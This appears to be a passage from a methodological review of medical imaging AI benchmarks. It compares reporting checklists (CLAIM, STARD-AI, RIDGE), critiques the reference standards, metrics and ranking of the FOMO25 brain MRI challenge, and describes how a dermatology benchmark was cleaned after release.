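Regulatory approval doesn't fill these gaps. Ong and colleagues found no published evidence of performance for seven of the 36 systems. Among the regulators, only the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) published a summary of the evidence for each device, so a buyer can look up the main trial. Prospective trials at several centres supported all three systems it had authorised, whereas several European approvals relied on retrospective data. The FDA's authorisations also list the cameras each system may work with, so a hospital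 can check whether the evidence covers its own equipment.

### What the reporting guidelines ask for

BIAS is written specifically for challenges, and Maier-Hein and colleagues encourage organisers to submit its checklist with their paper. MICCAI's 2018 submission form already included questions about who annotated the cases, under what rules, and how the organisers combined several annotations. It had no question about likely errors in the reference, which only 28% of the surveyed tasks had reported.

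Three other guidelines cover studies of algorithms, and a reader can also apply them to a challenge. *Checklist for Artificial Intelligence in Medical Imaging (CLAIM)* (Tejani, Klontzas and Gatti, 2024) updates a general checklist for imaging AI. *The STARD-AI reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies using artificial intelligence* (Sounderajah, Guni and Liu, 2025) adapts an older guideline for diagnostic tests. *RIDGE* (Maleki, Moy and colleagues, 2024) is for segmentation. The STARD-AI column below follows the wording of *The STARD-AI (Standards for Reporting of Diagnostic accuracy-Artificial Intelligence) checklist*.

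| What authors must report | CLAIM | STARD-AI | RIDGE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Method, in enough detail to repeat it | Yes, with example images for subjective grades | Yes | Yes |
| Why they chose this reference | Yes, with its likely errors and biases | If alternatives exist | If boundaries are ambiguous |
| Who annotated | Number, qualifications, training | Experience and background | Qualifications and training; typically at least three experts |
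| How much readers differed | Yes | No specific item | Yes |
| Whether readers saw clinical information or the AI's output | No specific item | Yes | No specific item |
| Indeterminate cases | No specific item | Yes | No specific item |
| Delay or treatment between image and reference test | No specific item | Yes | No specific item |

CLAIM and RIDGE are stronger on disagreement between readers, while STARD-AI is stronger on what the readers knew and which cases they couldn't settle. A benchmark can satisfy any one of them and still leave out something important, so it makes sense to check the reference against both CLAIM and STARD-AI. CLAIM also recommends the term "reference standard" instead of "ground truth".

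RIDGE is weaker on metrics. It recommends reporting both Dice and intersection over union for every experiment, although the second adds almost nothing to the first.

A claim to have followed a checklist is weak evidence without the completed form. *Self-reporting with checklists in AI research on medical imaging*, by the European Society of Radiology (ESR), summarises a review by Kocak, Keles and Akinci D'Antonoli of papers that cited the CLAIM checklist. Of these papers, 59% mentioned following it but offered no proof. When the reviewers checked item by item, an average of 81% of the claims held up. Scores also vary widely between fields. *Assessment of artificial intelligence (AI) reporting methodology in glioma MRI studies* found an average of 20 out of 42 items across 138 brain tumour studies, with ground truth among the weak areas. *Artificial Intelligence for Radiographic Diagnosis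 of Peri-Implantitis*, a review of AI for inflammation around dental implants, found an average of 73%, but few studies estimated their uncertainty.

### Applying the checks to FOMO25

The organisers of the brain MRI challenge FOMO25 state that they followed BIAS. *Towards Brain MRI Foundation Models for the Clinic* describes the challenge. Teams pretrained models on unlabelled scans, adapted them to three tasks with a small number of labelled cases from India or Boston, and submitted them for testing on scans from Danish hospitals. In the Method Track every team pretrained on the same 60,529 scans, and in the Open Track they could use any data.

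| | Infarct (tissue killed by lack of blood) | Meningioma (tumour of the brain's lining) | Age |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test cases | 320, half of them positive | 107 | 800 |
| Truth criterion | Hospital diagnosis code, checked on the scan | Outline with the tumour's tail, without the swelling around it | Age at the time of the scan |
| Readers per case | Two | One | None needed |
| Disagreement | Organisers dropped cases the readers couldn't agree on | Not measured | Not applicable |
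| Metrics | AUROC | Dice and NSD | Mean absolute error and correlation |

**Purpose.** The paper clearly states that the organisers wanted to know whether pretraining helps when labels are scarce and the scans come from new hospitals. That is a question about methods, and the tasks are stand-ins for clinical problems. One task, for example, is to predict a patient's age, which hospitals already have on record.

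The two readers who labelled the infarcts had doctorates and at least a year of residency, one in neurology and the other in radiology. That is enough detail for someone to dispute calling them experts. They consulted the radiology report when they were unsure, but the paper doesn't state whether they knew the diagnosis code while reading the scans. The labelling protocol also doesn't specify whether an old infarct counts. The most important omission is the number of cases dropped, because without it nobody can tell how much easier the test set is than the hospitals' ordinary scans.

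One reader outlined the meningiomas in 57 of the test cases and the other in 50. If one of them draws longer dural tails, the reference contains two conventions, and nobody measured the difference. This hardly matters for the gap between the best and worst Dice scores in the Method Track (0.261 and 0.003), but it could change the order of the teams at 0.181 and 0.171. The organisers took Dice and NSD from Metrics Reloaded, but the metrics section doesn't give the NSD tolerance, which they should have based on the reader variability they didn't measure.

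For the age task, the reference is close to perfect, but the metrics are weak. No standard recommendation exists for this kind of task, so the organisers used the average error in years and the correlation between predicted and real age. Correlation ignores a constant error, although the organisers justify it partly by saying that it penalises systematic bias. If three people are 30, 50 and 70 and an algorithm predicts 50, 70 and 90, the correlation is a perfect 1 and the average error is 20 years. Such an error is plausible in FOMO25 because the people in the labelled training cases were on average 13 years older than those in the test set.

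The choice of metrics affected third place in the Method Track, and possibly a prize. With both metrics, MaastrichtU-CDS came third with a mean rank of 4.67, ahead of TUKE with 4.83. If the organisers had used only the average error, TUKE would have come third with 4.67, and MaastrichtU-CDS would have had 5.17.

**Ranking and uncertainty.** FOMO25 handles both well. It gives its ranking formula, assigns the worst possible value to missing predictions, and reports resampling and significance tests. Each team had one attempt per task and track on the test set. But teams could submit without limit to a validation set from Danish hospitals, and they did so 322 times, so the test didn't measure only how well models handle unfamiliar scans.

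Readers can also use the published ranks to recalculate the standings with one task left out at a time. FOMO2JOMO stays first in the Method Track whichever task is left out. LatentCampus loses first place in the Open Track if either the infarct or the meningioma task is left out. Readers can therefore be much more confident in the Method Track's winner than in the Open Track's.

FOMO2JOMO's win doesn't show that its pretraining method was the best, though. Teams adapted their own models, so the ranking compares whole pipelines rather than pretraining alone, as the organisers acknowledge. The ranking also covers only one task of each type, so it can't show that a method is good at segmentation in general.

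The claim that the best pretrained models beat specialist models trained on local data needs even more care. The paper describes the Danish training set for those specialists as notably larger than the one the teams had. That is true for infarcts (80 cases against 21), but the meningioma sets had 25 and 23 cases, and the age sets both had 200. The comparison shows that pretraining can make up for having little local data, but not that a hospital with thousands of labelled scans should stop using them.

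### Repairing a benchmark after release

Organisers can fix some of these problems years later. Gröger, Lionetti and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Reliable Dermatology Evaluation Benchmarks*, cleaned six public collections of skin images with this procedure:

1. Software ranks the images by how likely they are to be irrelevant, mislabelled or near duplicates of another image.
2. Three practising experts go down each list and answer yes or no.
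3. An expert stops after 58 consecutive "no" answers. A run that long would occur about 5% of the time if 5% of the images still had the problem.
4. The researchers remove an irrelevant image, or one of a pair of duplicates, only if all three experts agree.

They then rescored two existing skin cancer algorithms. Removing only nine of the 656 images in the DDI collection lowered one algorithm's AUROC by 1.0% and raised the other's by 0.1%. On four other collections, neither algorithm's AUROC changed by more than 0.3%. The sixth collection had no problems to fix. Cleaning therefore mattered little for most of these benchmarks, but nobody could have known that beforehand. Cleaning needn't be expensive either, since people without medical training were about as good as the experts at spotting duplicates in the largest collection.

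Gröger and colleagues did not correct the wrong labels. The experts had seen only the images that the software found suspicious, so correcting those would have favoured algorithms that resemble the software. Some labels came from pathology, and a dermatologist looking at a photograph shouldn't overrule a biopsy. Gröger and colleagues instead published an estimate of how many labels were wrong. For DDI, it was 1.2% if all three experts had to agree and 6.6% if two were enough. By the 2f rule, label errors could account for a lead of about 2 percentage points in the first case and 13 in the second.

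Organisers who do want to correct labels can avoid the bias by also checking a random sample. If none of 200 randomly chosen labels is wrong, the error rate is probably below 1.5%. Organisers should apply the original truth criterion, publish each change with its reason, give the new labels a version number, and rescore every entry, not just the top-ranked ones. They should also keep the old labels available so that people can reproduce the results in earlier papers.

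Publishing the individual readings lets other researchers do much of this work, including trying soft labels or leaving out one reader. But teams can train on any test labels they can see. An organiser who wants to reuse a test set can keep its readings private and run the analyses in-house, or release them when the benchmark closes.

FOMO25 would be fairly easy to repair. Its test data are private, but the teams submitted working software, so the organisers could rescore the entries without asking anyone to take part again. They could have each reader outline the other's meningiomas, 107 outlines in all, and report whether the ranking changes. They could also state how many infarct cases they dropped.
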